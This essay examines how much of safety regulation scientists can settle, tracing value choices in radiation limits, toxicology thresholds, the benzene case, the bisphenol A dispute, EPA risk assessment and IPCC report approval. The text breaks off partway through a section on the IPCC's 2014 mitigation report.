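# How Much of AI Safety Regulation Can Scientists Write?

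## What a safety rule decides, and which parts science can settle

AI safety regulation is the body of laws, codes and technical standards meant to limit the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do. Legislators pass the laws, but scientists and engineers write much of the detail, such as which risks a developer has to look for, which tests it has to run, and what result should stop a release. An expert drafter is someone who writes the text of a rule rather than only advising on it. Scientists and engineers were shaping rules in other fields before AI. Toxicologists work out limits for chemicals in food and water, climate scientists write the assessments behind temperature targets, and engineers draft the codes for nuclear plants. People in all these fields argue about how much of a finished rule is a finding and how much is a value choice, which evidence alone cannot settle because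 it depends on what people care about and how much.

### Four questions behind one radiation limit

The original rules of the US Atomic Energy Commission, then the country's nuclear regulator, let a nuclear installation expose groups of people nearby to an average of up to 170 millirems of radiation a year. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used this limit to show how far research can support such a number. Anyone who sets such a limit has to answer four questions.

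A safety rule has to specify which harms count. Weinberg wrote about genetic mutations, but a regulator could add cancers or count only deaths. Biologists can list the effects of radiation, but no experiment shows which ones the law should count. The use of an average matters too, because an average limit of 170 millirems lets one household receive twice that dose as long as its neighbours receive little.

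A safety rule also decides how much risk to accept. Weinberg estimated that 150 millirems, close to the legal limit, would raise the rate of spontaneous mutations in mice by half a per cent. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on what people get in exchange, and on whether those who benefit are the ones who bear the risk. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026), a paper on engineering risk analysis, argues more generally that probabilities can inform a judgment about what is tolerable, sometimes strongly, but do not settle it.

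Evidence helps most in deciding how to measure the risk, but even here there isn't enough of it. Experimenters had found that 30 roentgens of X-rays, about 200 times the dose in question, double the mutation rate in mice. To estimate the effect of 150 millirems from that result, somebody has to assume a shape for the curve between dose and effect. A straight line gives the half per cent increase. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence for a quadratic curve, on which the effect falls with the square of the dose. A purely quadratic curve would make the increase 200 times smaller, or 0.0025 per cent.

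The last question is how much proof to require, and from whom. Testing the half per cent directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent. Statisticians can tell a regulator how many mice each confidence level requires, but not which level to demand. When the experiment is too large to run, they also cannot say whether the regulator should rule against the operator, who cannot show that the dose is harmless, or the objector, who cannot show that it does harm. Weinberg points out that no finite experiment can prove a complete absence of harm, so a rule that demanded such proof from operators would permit no dose at all.

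### Risk assessment, risk management and trans-science

Regulators usually deal with this mixture by splitting the work. Scientists do the risk assessment, which means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Officials with a political mandate do the risk management, which means deciding what to do about the estimated risk, including whether to accept it. A 1983 US report turned this division into official practice. It lets a minister reject a recommendation without pretending that the science is wrong, and it gives scientists some protection against pressure to skew an estimate.

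But two of the four questions don't fit neatly into this division between assessing and managing risk. Somebody has to choose the harms before anyone can estimate them, and the standard of proof shapes the estimate. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) calls the neat division a façade, which scientists and policymakers maintain by pretending that all thought about consequences happens on the management side. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski raises a similar concern about lawmakers who treat AI harms as risks to manage. This approach can present policy decisions as technical ones, and it deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify.

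Weinberg argued that this split leaves out questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that scientists cannot answer. He called these trans-scientific. The question the mouse experiment would answer is one, because the experiment is too expensive to run. The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident is another. Engineers put it at around one in ten million per reactor per year, and checking that figure by observation would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with about one accident expected in that time. Weinberg also included predictions about particular people, such as President Kennedy's guess at what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis, and choices about which research is most worth doing.

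That grouping combines different kinds of questions, and a letter to the journal that published the article objected to it. The letter, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, separates questions that the methods of science can never answer from questions that scientists cannot answer yet. For anyone writing a rule, a gap in present knowledge is a reason to set a provisional limit and a date for revising it, but more research will not settle a question about values.

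Weinberg thought a scientist's first duty in such disputes was to say where the science stops, and that scientists were bad at doing so. When the scientists Gofman and Tamplin disagreed with most of their nuclear colleagues about low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that nobody could resolve the question.

### Inductive risk

Weinberg left properly scientific questions to scientists, but a separate argument holds that values enter there as well. Richard Rudner gave its best-known version in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence ever makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical matter. In Rudner's example, we would require more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic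 ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

A little arithmetic makes the argument exact. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch and puts the probability that it is good at p. Passing a bad batch costs H, and rejecting a good one costs W. The expected cost of passing the batch is (1 − p) × H, and the expected cost of rejecting it is p × W. Passing is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

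p > H / (H + W)

Suppose that passing a poisonous batch of the drug would do 999 times as much damage as discarding a good one. The laboratory should then pass a batch only if p, the probability that it is good, is above 99.9 per cent. If passing a bad lot of buckles does four times as much damage as scrapping a good lot, the threshold is 80 per cent. A test result that leaves p at 95 per cent would therefore justify passing the buckles but fall far short for the drug. Both ratios are invented, but a real laboratory would need such a ratio and could not get it from the test results.

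Rudner placed the value judgment at the end of an inquiry, when somebody accepts a conclusion. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) found it much earlier, in studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Researchers compare dosed animals with undosed ones and have to choose how large a difference counts as real. A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more true effects. Missed effects tend to lead to rules too weak to protect public health, while false alarms tend to lead to rules that burden industry more than they should. Reducing both errors at once takes more animals, and a two-year study with 200 rats already cost roughly $3 million.

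Douglas's most telling case is a dioxin study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and that became central to regulation. A pathologist re-read its slides of rat livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed even though the slides were the same. The seven could not agree on how to classify what they saw and settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after their reading. A pathologist will understate the danger by calling every borderline growth harmless, or overstate it by calling them all cancerous. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have helped much, because the livers of rats on higher doses had other visible damage.

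### Jeffrey's reply, and what remains of it

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite lesson from Rudner's article. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses, and instead report probabilities and let other people decide.

Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. To put figures on the case, suppose the doctor needs 99.9 per cent confidence that the batch is safe, the vet needs 90, and the tests support 95. Declaring the batch safe would endanger the children, and declaring it unsafe would deny the monkeys a vaccine that is good enough for them. A scientist who instead reports "95 per cent" lets the doctor and the vet each apply their own standard.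 Applied to regulation, this is probably the cleanest defence of separating assessment, where scientists supply the number, from management, where someone with political authority sets the threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this response. He wrote that to report a probability of 95 per cent is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 95 per cent, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he granted that the difficulty was weighty. He also admitted that his account does not much resemble science as people know it. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no degree of confirmation to them.

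Douglas gives a more practical answer, which is that by the time a probability reaches an official, the pathologists have read the slides and the statisticians have chosen their test. An official who receives "95 per cent" cannot see those choices or reverse them. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, add that no formal method removes the trade-offs in an inquiry. Hedging also involves a trade-off, because a vaguer statement is less likely to be wrong but tells the reader less. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, starting from the form in which they have to communicate their results.

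The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* entry describes two further defences of Jeffrey's position. Gregor Betz holds that scientists can largely avoid value judgments if they state their uncertainty carefully enough, using ranges or verbal grades where they cannot justify precise probabilities. This does not address choices made earlier in an inquiry. Isaac Levi held that professional conventions, such as treating a result as significant at the 5 per cent level, leave the individual scientist with no ethical choice to make. The value judgment is then in the convention, but this is still an improvement for a regulator, because a legislature can read and change a written convention.

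Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may never replace evidence. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone can enforce this limit. The encyclopedia's example is a scientist who dislikes the consequences of wrongly accepting a hypothesis and so chooses a statistical model likely to count against it. That choice could be reasonable caution, or the scientist could have chosen the conclusion in advance.

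Jeffrey's advice still seems worth following. Experts who report "95 per cent, by these conventions" leave a political body more to decide than experts who report "safe". But the 95 still depends on value judgements, so a body that decides only on the final threshold has left some of those judgements to its experts.

### Who sets the ends

In the 1960s, the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas described three models of the relationship between experts and politicians. In the first, politicians choose the ends and experts find the means. In the second, experts in effect decide, because the facts are supposed to point to one best course. In the third, the two sides talk and revise ends and means together.

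Most officials would probably describe their work in terms of the first model. Weinberg opens his article by calling that model oversimplified because ends and means can hardly be separated. He argues that an end has side effects that need scientific study, and a means has effects that people care about for other reasons. The radiation limit is an example. Engineers learned to build reactors that released a hundredth or less of what the original rules allowed, and regulators began to lower the limit to match. The lower figure became a goal only after it proved achievable, as one would expect under the third model. The second model fits the case worst, since no measurement made 170 millirems, or a hundredth of it, the correct answer.

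Later writers mostly take positions between the first model and the third. The political scientist Roger Pielke wants experts to act as honest brokers who widen the range of options, explain which goals each would serve, and leave the choice to politicians. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier 2021) proposes something close to this. Advisers should state value premises openly without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages for different social goals. This repairs the first model, but somebody still has to decide which packages to work out. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied scientific advisory committees at US regulatory agencies, found that advisers and officials negotiated the border between science and policy as they worked. If advice is usually produced this way, a rule that assigns "the science" to one body and "the policy" to another describes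 the result of that negotiation but gives advisers and officials little help in reaching it.

The democratic objection to rule by experts applies even when the experts are right. The political theorist Harold Laski, whom Weinberg quotes, wrote in 1930 that every expert judgment that is not purely factual carries a scheme of values with no special validity. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, argues that if scientists have both authority over what the public must believe and full autonomy in setting the burden of proof, a society whose values differ from theirs has no recourse. She would let scientists keep their authority but not their autonomy in setting the burden of proof.

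Experts who present value choices as pure science may not even get the deference they hope for. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* observes that anyone with enough money can nearly always find a credentialed expert with a respectable technical case for the other side. Douglas cites Charles Herrick and Dale Jamieson's review of how the popular media used the phrase "junk science" between 1995 and 2000. Most of the studies given that label had no obvious flaw, such as fraud or missing peer review, but their critics disliked what the results implied.

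There is also a strong case for delegating. Legislators lack the time and training to set thousands of limits, and they face elections in which a popular exemption can win more votes than a sound limit. Weinberg described a dispute over emergency cooling systems in reactors. Small-scale tests had raised doubts, the dispute had moved into public licensing hearings, and he feared that political pressure would force a decision before the engineers had finished. He still favoured open debate, and gave it some of the credit for American reactors having more safety systems than Soviet ones. Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors had no containment shells. The comparison is weak evidence because, as Weinberg acknowledged, the United States also had an influential expert committee on reactor safety.

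Politicians can also delegate a decision to limit their own later choices. The Nixon administration linked social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would no longer depend on party bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the index contains contested assumptions about what makes people better off. But elected politicians had chosen to use it, and their successors could change it. The main condition for delegating a value choice without losing control of it seems to be that the people who delegate can recognize the choice and take it back.

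How much control governments keep over rules that experts write depends on the legal form. They keep the most when experts only advise. A committee makes a recommendation, and a minister or agency can decide otherwise, though sometimes only by giving reasons. Governments can also have experts draft a text and keep the power to adopt it, as with the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers. Their control then depends on whether they can amend the draft, since a body that can only accept or reject a draft will usually accept it. Legislators may instead refer to a private standard. Many US states, for example, write the National Electrical Code, which a private association publishes, into their own law. Legislators have had the chance to read the standard if the statute names a particular edition, but if it names whatever edition is current, a private committee can change the law by revising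 its document. A statute can also create an independent regulator, give it a broad aim and let it issue binding rules. US reactor licensing in Weinberg's day required "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety, and a licensing board decided what was reasonable. Courts can check whether such a regulator has kept within its powers and followed its procedures, but judges seldom substitute their own technical judgment for the agency's.

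## Toxicology thresholds: from animal tests to a legal limit

A legal limit for a chemical in food usually starts with an animal study. Toxicologists give groups of rats or mice different daily doses and compare each group with animals that received none. The longest studies last for most of the animals' lives. Calculating a limit from the results is mostly arithmetic, but it requires several numbers that do not come from the study.

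### Dividing by a hundred

Suppose that rats stay healthy on 5 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight a day but develop liver damage at 15 milligrams, the next dose tested. Toxicologists call 5 mg/kg the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose without observed harm. They divide it by an uncertainty factor, usually 100, to get 0.05 mg/kg a day. Regulators call this figure the acceptable daily intake for a food additive and the tolerable daily intake for a contaminant. For a 60-kilogram adult, it comes to 3 mg a day.

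Whether toxicologists see harm at a given dose depends on how many animals they test. If a dose harms 5 per cent of animals, a group of 10 will show no harm about 60 per cent of the time, and a group of 50 about 8 per cent of the time. A small study therefore tends to give a higher "safe" dose than a large one. To correct for this, toxicologists now often use a benchmark dose instead. They fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups, read off the dose that harms some chosen share of animals, often an extra 10 per cent, and take the lower end of the statistical range around it. A small study has a wider range and so leads to a stricter limit. But somebody has to choose 10 per cent rather than 5 or 1, and decide which changes in an animal count as harm.

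Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the factor of 100 for food additives in 1954 (see the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*). Dourson and Stara (1983) list the reasons toxicologists had given for it, including differences among the people exposed, the difficulty of estimating how much people eat, and the possibility that chemicals in the diet reinforce one another. Later writers gave the usual explanation, that the 100 is the product of two factors of 10, one for the difference between animals and humans and one for the differences among humans.

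That doesn't make 100 a bad choice. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat such rules as methods for reaching a decision, not as definitions of what is right. People use them because the rules are simple and because the people deciding can't, or won't, wait for better data. Toxicologists often add another factor of 10 when the only study was short, which would cut the 3 mg in the example to 0.3 mg. Evidence about a particular chemical can support a larger or smaller factor, but how much protection to require against what nobody has measured is a value choice.

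### When no dose counts as safe

Regulators treat many carcinogens differently. A single damaged cell might grow into a tumour, so they assume that every dose adds some risk and that the risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls. Nuclear regulators make the same assumption about radiation. With no safe dose to divide, toxicologists calculate a slope, the extra lifetime risk per unit of daily dose, and somebody else supplies an acceptance criterion, the level of risk above which exposure may not go. The permitted dose is then:

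permitted dose = target risk ÷ slope

Suppose this time that 5 mg/kg a day gives tumours to an extra 10 per cent of rats. The slope is 0.1 ÷ 5, or 0.02 per mg/kg. If humans respond as rats do, a target of one extra cancer per 100,000 people permits 0.0005 mg/kg a day, which is 0.03 mg for a 60 kg adult. A target of one in a million permits 0.003 mg a day. The second limit is ten times stricter, although both are based on the same experimental data. If 300 million people took the permitted dose all their lives, the first target would allow 3,000 extra cancers and the second 300.

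If the toxicologists had divided 5 mg/kg by 100 as before, the adult's limit would have been 3 mg a day, a thousand times the one-in-a-million dose. On the straight line, that dose carries a risk of one in a thousand. The assumption about the curve therefore matters even more than the target. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, by the legal scholar Wagner (1995), cites risk estimates for the same saccharin exposure that ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, depending on the curve.

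Some curves have better biological support than others, so the choice is not arbitrary. A 1994 expert committee, which Wagner quotes, gave three reasons for using the straight line as the default. The line had substantial support in data and theory, using it was more cautious than using most plausible alternatives, and regulators ought to be cautious when they don't know which curve is right. The first two reasons are scientific conclusions, but the third is a policy judgment, as the committee said.

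### The 1983 report and its critics

Disputes over saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos led Congress to ask for a study of how federal agencies assess the risks of such substances. The resulting National Research Council report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), is the source of the official split between risk assessment and risk management. It divides an assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether the chemical causes a given harm, how the harm varies with dose, how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and what the resulting risk is and how uncertain that estimate is.

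The committee thought those steps involved policy too. It wrote that at many points the evidence runs out and assessors have to choose among several plausible inferences. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the economic and political choices in risk management. It recommended writing them down beforehand in guidelines that every federal agency would share, with room for exceptions when a particular chemical called for one. A later National Academies account explains that if the choices weren't fixed in advance, an individual assessor could make them case by case, or a manager who already wanted to regulate, or not to, could pressure the assessor.

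The report recommended a conceptual distinction between assessment and management, not the separation of assessors from managers that it has a reputation for. The National Research Council committee considered moving assessment to a separate organisation but rejected the idea because assessors and managers need to talk to each other, a separate body would respond more slowly to the agencies' needs, and the evidence showed no clear advantage for any one structure.

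Critics reject even the conceptual line. The legal scholar Joel Yellin argued in the same year that environmental controversies cannot be split into technical and legal parts. Wagner thinks the parts are generally separable, but she shows how closely they alternate. Her *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003) draws the steps in setting a limit for formaldehyde in drinking water as a zigzag between science and policy. Science offers limited help in deciding whether to count benign tumours or only malignant ones. Statisticians can calculate how many more tumours the dosed animals had. Assessors then have to make policy choices about which curve to use to extrapolate the result to low doses, and how much more sensitive than mice to assume people are. How much water an adult drinks is again a matter of measurement.

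Setting a limit alternates between scientific and policy judgments, so the work is hard to divide between two offices, but each step can be labeled as one or the other. Shared guidelines let an agency make each choice once, in public, before anyone knows which company it will cost money. Exceptions weaken this protection, because whoever decides that a chemical deserves one is choosing case by case and can see the consequences.

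### Benzene and "significant risk"

In 1980 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an agency could set a limit without first saying how much risk was too much. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene, found in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as the industry could manage. An industry witness calculated that, even on the most cautious extrapolation, existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. OSHA refused to rely on that figure and pointed to a study that had found seven excess leukaemia deaths among about 600 people at higher exposures.

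Five of the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to strike down the new limit, though they did not agree on all the reasons. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so OSHA first had to show that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water plainly not significant, but thought a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left the agency to choose a point between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

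The industry's own estimate of two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years was close to the upper example, since over a 45-year working life it comes to about one death per 2,000 workers. According to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, Stevens had said at the oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." OSHA issued the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. It has since used Stevens's illustration of one in a thousand as a benchmark for significant risk, and in practice as the criterion for acceptable risk.

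The justices also disagreed about who should have made the choice. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that calling a risk significant is a policy judgment, and that the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, exercises the legislature's powers when making it. Justice Lewis Powell wanted OSHA to also show that the costs were reasonable in relation to the benefits. Justice William Rehnquist thought Congress had no right to delegate the decision at all. In his view, elected legislators should decide whether to disregard a statistical chance of future deaths because preventing them is expensive, and the statute gave the Secretary no indication of where to stop.

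Stevens gave OSHA more freedom in interpreting the evidence. The agency did not need anything like scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions and risk protecting workers too much, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported those assumptions. In effect, he accepted inductive risk as part of the agency's job, but he would not let a cautious reading of the data replace a decision about how much risk was too much.

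### Limits that a private committee wrote

OSHA took its older benzene limit from an existing standard. The 1970 act that set up the system told the Secretary to adopt existing consensus standards within two years, without the usual rule-making procedure, and to choose the most protective one where they conflicted. For benzene, the choice was between 10 ppm from the American National Standards Institute and 25 ppm from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Despite its name, ACGIH is a private association. Its committee publishes "threshold limit values" for workplace air, and several hundred of them became US law in this way.

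Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, examined the sources of these values. Unpublished communications from companies were important for 104 substances, and for 15 of them the committee's documentation cited nothing else. Castleman and Ziem tried to get copies, mostly without success. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a given limit was based on the level at which workers fell ill or on what was convenient for companies.

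A past chairman of the committee replied that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious health effects when exposures stayed at or below the limits. This claim is hard to test, because a cancer can take decades to appear and a worker's doctor may never learn what was in the air. ACGIH also published operating guidelines for the committee in 1989. But the next edition of its documentation dropped the citations to the company communications, as Castleman (1994) complained in *ACGIH*, and this made the evidence behind the limits harder to check.

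OSHA relied on the same committee again in 1989, when it updated its limits for air contaminants in a single rule. The government's research institute for workplace health had recommended limits for 59 of the substances. OSHA's limits were typically 2.5 times as high, and up to 1,000 times as high. OSHA left out another 42 substances that the institute had assessed, solely because ACGIH had no value for them. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance, as the benzene decision required. Most US workplace limits therefore still date from 1971. The courts required a careful finding before each new limit, but OSHA had adopted the private committee's old numbers without one, so this requirement kept in place the limits with the least public justification.

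### Wagner's charge

Agencies that have to defend a limit in court have a reason to make it look like a scientific finding. Wagner argues that US agencies routinely did this in what she calls a "science charade", exaggerating science's role in a limit to avoid answering for the policy choices in it. She found rules hundreds of pages long in which the main policy decisions appeared, at best, as "agency judgments" with no further explanation. Some agencies made the cautious choice to use the upper end of a range of cancer risks, then called the result an "estimate".

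Wagner distinguishes officials who did this knowingly from those who were not being dishonest but passed the whole task to agency scientists, who then filled the gaps with their own values. The incentives she lists include judicial review, statutes that demand a scientific basis, and the public's greater difficulty in challenging a technical decision. She argues that the practice causes delay as well as secrecy, because experts keep arguing over questions that no experiment will answer. By 1987 agencies had issued fewer than 15 per cent of the standards that science-based statutes called for. She would require agencies to mark which parts of a rule are science and which are policy, and have courts check the marking.

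Lawyers for industry liked Wagner's diagnosis. *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003), written by counsel for the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, ranks her article among the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. A company that dislikes a strict limit gains a good deal if it can describe the cautious assumptions behind it as mere policy, and Wagner's definitions make that easier than it should be. She counts a major disagreement among scientists as a policy question even when they disagree about how to interpret data. That is sensible when a regulator must act this year, but it could let an official settle by preference a dispute that another study might have resolved.

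### Bisphenol A

Europe has had such a split over bisphenol A, or BPA, a chemical in some plastics and in the linings of food cans. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on food risks but makes no law. In 2015 its experts set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. EFSA (2023) re-evaluated BPA and replaced this with 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times less. Science Media Centre Spain (2023) reports that the review covered 800 newer studies and that the working group combined EFSA-appointed scientists with experts from seven national governments. On the day EFSA published its new value, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) published its own, which was 1,000 times higher, according to BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023).

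| Source of the value | Tolerable daily intake per kg | For a 60 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4 micrograms | 240 micrograms |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 nanograms | 12 micrograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | 0.012 micrograms |

EFSA's *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk* defines a tolerable daily intake as an amount people can consume over a lifetime "without presenting an appreciable risk to health". Both bodies accepted this definition but disagreed about what counts as a sign of harm. EFSA started from mice in which BPA had raised the share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. It converted the mouse dose to a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram and divided by 50, which included an extra factor of 2 because other effects might appear at still lower doses. BfR replied that a relative increase in Th17 cells does not predict illness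 in people and should not be the basis for a limit. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, objected on similar grounds, saying that nobody had demonstrated a causal link in animals or humans (Medical Xpress, 2023).

They also disagreed about which studies to trust. BfR criticised how EFSA had selected and weighted the literature, while *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (2024) points out that earlier assessments by EFSA and its US counterpart had relied on industry-funded studies that followed official test guidelines. After public consultation, EFSA set its final value five times higher than the 0.04 nanograms proposed in its draft, as Britain's Committee on Toxicity (2023) notes.

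Much of this dispute is factual, since researchers can in principle find out whether the change in immune cells leads to disease. But research can't settle whether a regulator should wait for the answer. EFSA treated an early biological change as enough to act on, while the German and medicines agencies wanted a firmer link to illness. That difference in the standard of proof changed the result by a factor of 1,000, and it arose within the stage that the official scheme calls assessment.

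Turning a tolerable intake into a legal limit requires further assumptions. Under the EU's earlier rule, at most 0.05 mg of BPA could pass from packaging into each kilogram of food, and the Committee on Toxicity (2026) confirms that this limit was based on the 2015 value. The regulators assumed a 60 kg adult who eats a kilogram of packaged food a day, and they allotted packaging a fifth of the tolerable intake. That adult's tolerable intake was 240 micrograms a day, and a fifth of that is 48 micrograms, or about 0.05 mg. The same calculation with EFSA's 2023 value gives 2.4 nanograms per kilogram of food, far below what routine laboratory tests can detect.

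In December 2024, after a vote by the member states, the European Commission instead banned BPA in materials that touch food, including can coatings and plastic bottles, with narrow exceptions and transition periods of up to three years. It relied on EFSA's opinion but may not have needed its exact limit. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* puts adults' daily intake at 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram, from exposure data that EFSA had compiled in 2015. By those figures, everybody's intake was several hundred times EFSA's new limit, and some adults exceeded the German limit too. Exposure has probably fallen since, but EFSA made no new estimate of it in 2023. The Commission and the member states still had to decide that replacing BPA was worth the cost, and they had the authority to do so.

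### US chemical assessment in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the question of who makes the choices in an assessment has led to a reorganisation. Since 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had kept a central collection of toxicity values, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). Assessments went through external peer review and public comment, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, and other public health agencies used the results. ProPublica reports that from 1996 the programme was part of the EPA's research office, which the agency deliberately kept separate from the offices that write rules.

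In a January 2025 letter organised by the American Chemistry Council, more than 80 industry groups asked the EPA to stop relying on these assessments. That July the agency's head announced that he would dismantle the research office, as Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA’s Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal* describes. The EPA began reassigning the office's scientists in September, and IRIS stopped being part of the office in February 2026.

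In April 2026, the EPA's deputy administrator settled what would replace the central IRIS programme. His memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), hands all risk assessment to the offices that write the rules. His central argument resembles Wagner's. He writes that the choices of uncertainty factors, the level of response that counts as adverse, the population to protect and the shape of the dose curve are all "science policy judgments" that depend partly on what each statute requires, so one central programme should not make them for the entire agency. He adds that Congress never authorised IRIS, and that the pesticide office already does its own full assessments.

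Fotouhi also objects to the caution built into the old values. When assessors make a cautious choice at every step, the effects multiply, which is a real problem because three factors of 10 make 1,000. Critics say that the IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment, came out at least 10,000 times below levels that occur naturally in the body. But the two choices that Fotouhi quantifies for ethylene oxide, the curve and the use of an upper confidence limit, lowered the value by at most a factor of five. The National Association of Manufacturers had complained in 2025 that IRIS led to "overly burdensome regulations", which is an objection to the consequences of the values more than to the toxicology.

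The 1983 committee might not have opposed the move, since it found no clear advantage in any one structure. But it wanted shared guidelines for the choices made within an assessment, and Fotouhi leaves those choices to each office. An official who knows what a rule will cost can now also decide which curve to use. The argument for this is that the official answers to a political appointee and works under a statute, in a way that the central programme's scientists did not. The argument against it, which led the 1983 committee to ask for guidelines, is that someone who wants a particular outcome can get it by adjusting an assumption.

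In the memo, Fotouhi also tells the offices to review existing regulations that used IRIS values, and he encourages outside users to do the same, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. The EPA told ProPublica that the directive would not put people at risk, and that any change to a permit or standard must still go through a process with public participation. The memo lets each office decide how to make its assessments available, so it is less clear how the public will see the dose curves and uncertainty factors behind a new standard.

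## Climate targets: scientific assessment and government approval

Governments are more directly involved in assessing climate science than in assessing chemicals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Every six or seven years it recruits several hundred unpaid scientists to assess published research. They write three volumes, on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (cutting emissions). Governments set the scope of the assessment and approve the summary that most readers rely on, but the panel does not set climate targets.

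### How the IPCC writes a report

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2018), a meeting of experts drafts an outline, and governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected officers choose among the nominees. The drafts go through two rounds of review, the first by experts and the second by experts and governments.

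Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole without discussing individual lines, and the lead authors stay responsible for the content. Governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus, in a session that can last a week. Authors attend the session to check that each sentence still matches the chapters. A government can therefore get a sentence softened or cut, but it should not be able to insert one that the chapters don't support. Authors sometimes have to adjust a chapter afterwards to keep it consistent with the summary.

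Delegates argue over wording because sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches and shape climate negotiations, as *The Politics of Approval* describes. Delegates from the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of the most recent synthesis report's summary during its approval in 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The main argument for the procedure is that a government that has agreed to every line can hardly dispute the findings later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), which compares the IPCC with the UN's new scientific panel on AI, notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

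The procedures require the summary to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". In practice, authors write conditional statements. They can describe what 2°C of warming would do to coral reefs, or how fast emissions must fall to stay below 2°C, but they may not recommend 2°C as a target. This role is close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists, and to Pielke's honest broker. The requirement leaves open who decides which conditions authors examine and how they present the results.

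### The figures that governments removed in 2014

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's mitigation report. The draft contained figures that grouped countries by World Bank income category and showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions. The 1992 UN climate convention instead assigns heavier duties to a fixed list of industrialised countries. Some developing countries feared that others would use the income groups to argue for new duties in the coming Paris negotiations. Approval requires consensus, so their objections were enough to remove the figures from the summary, but the figures stayed in the underlying report.

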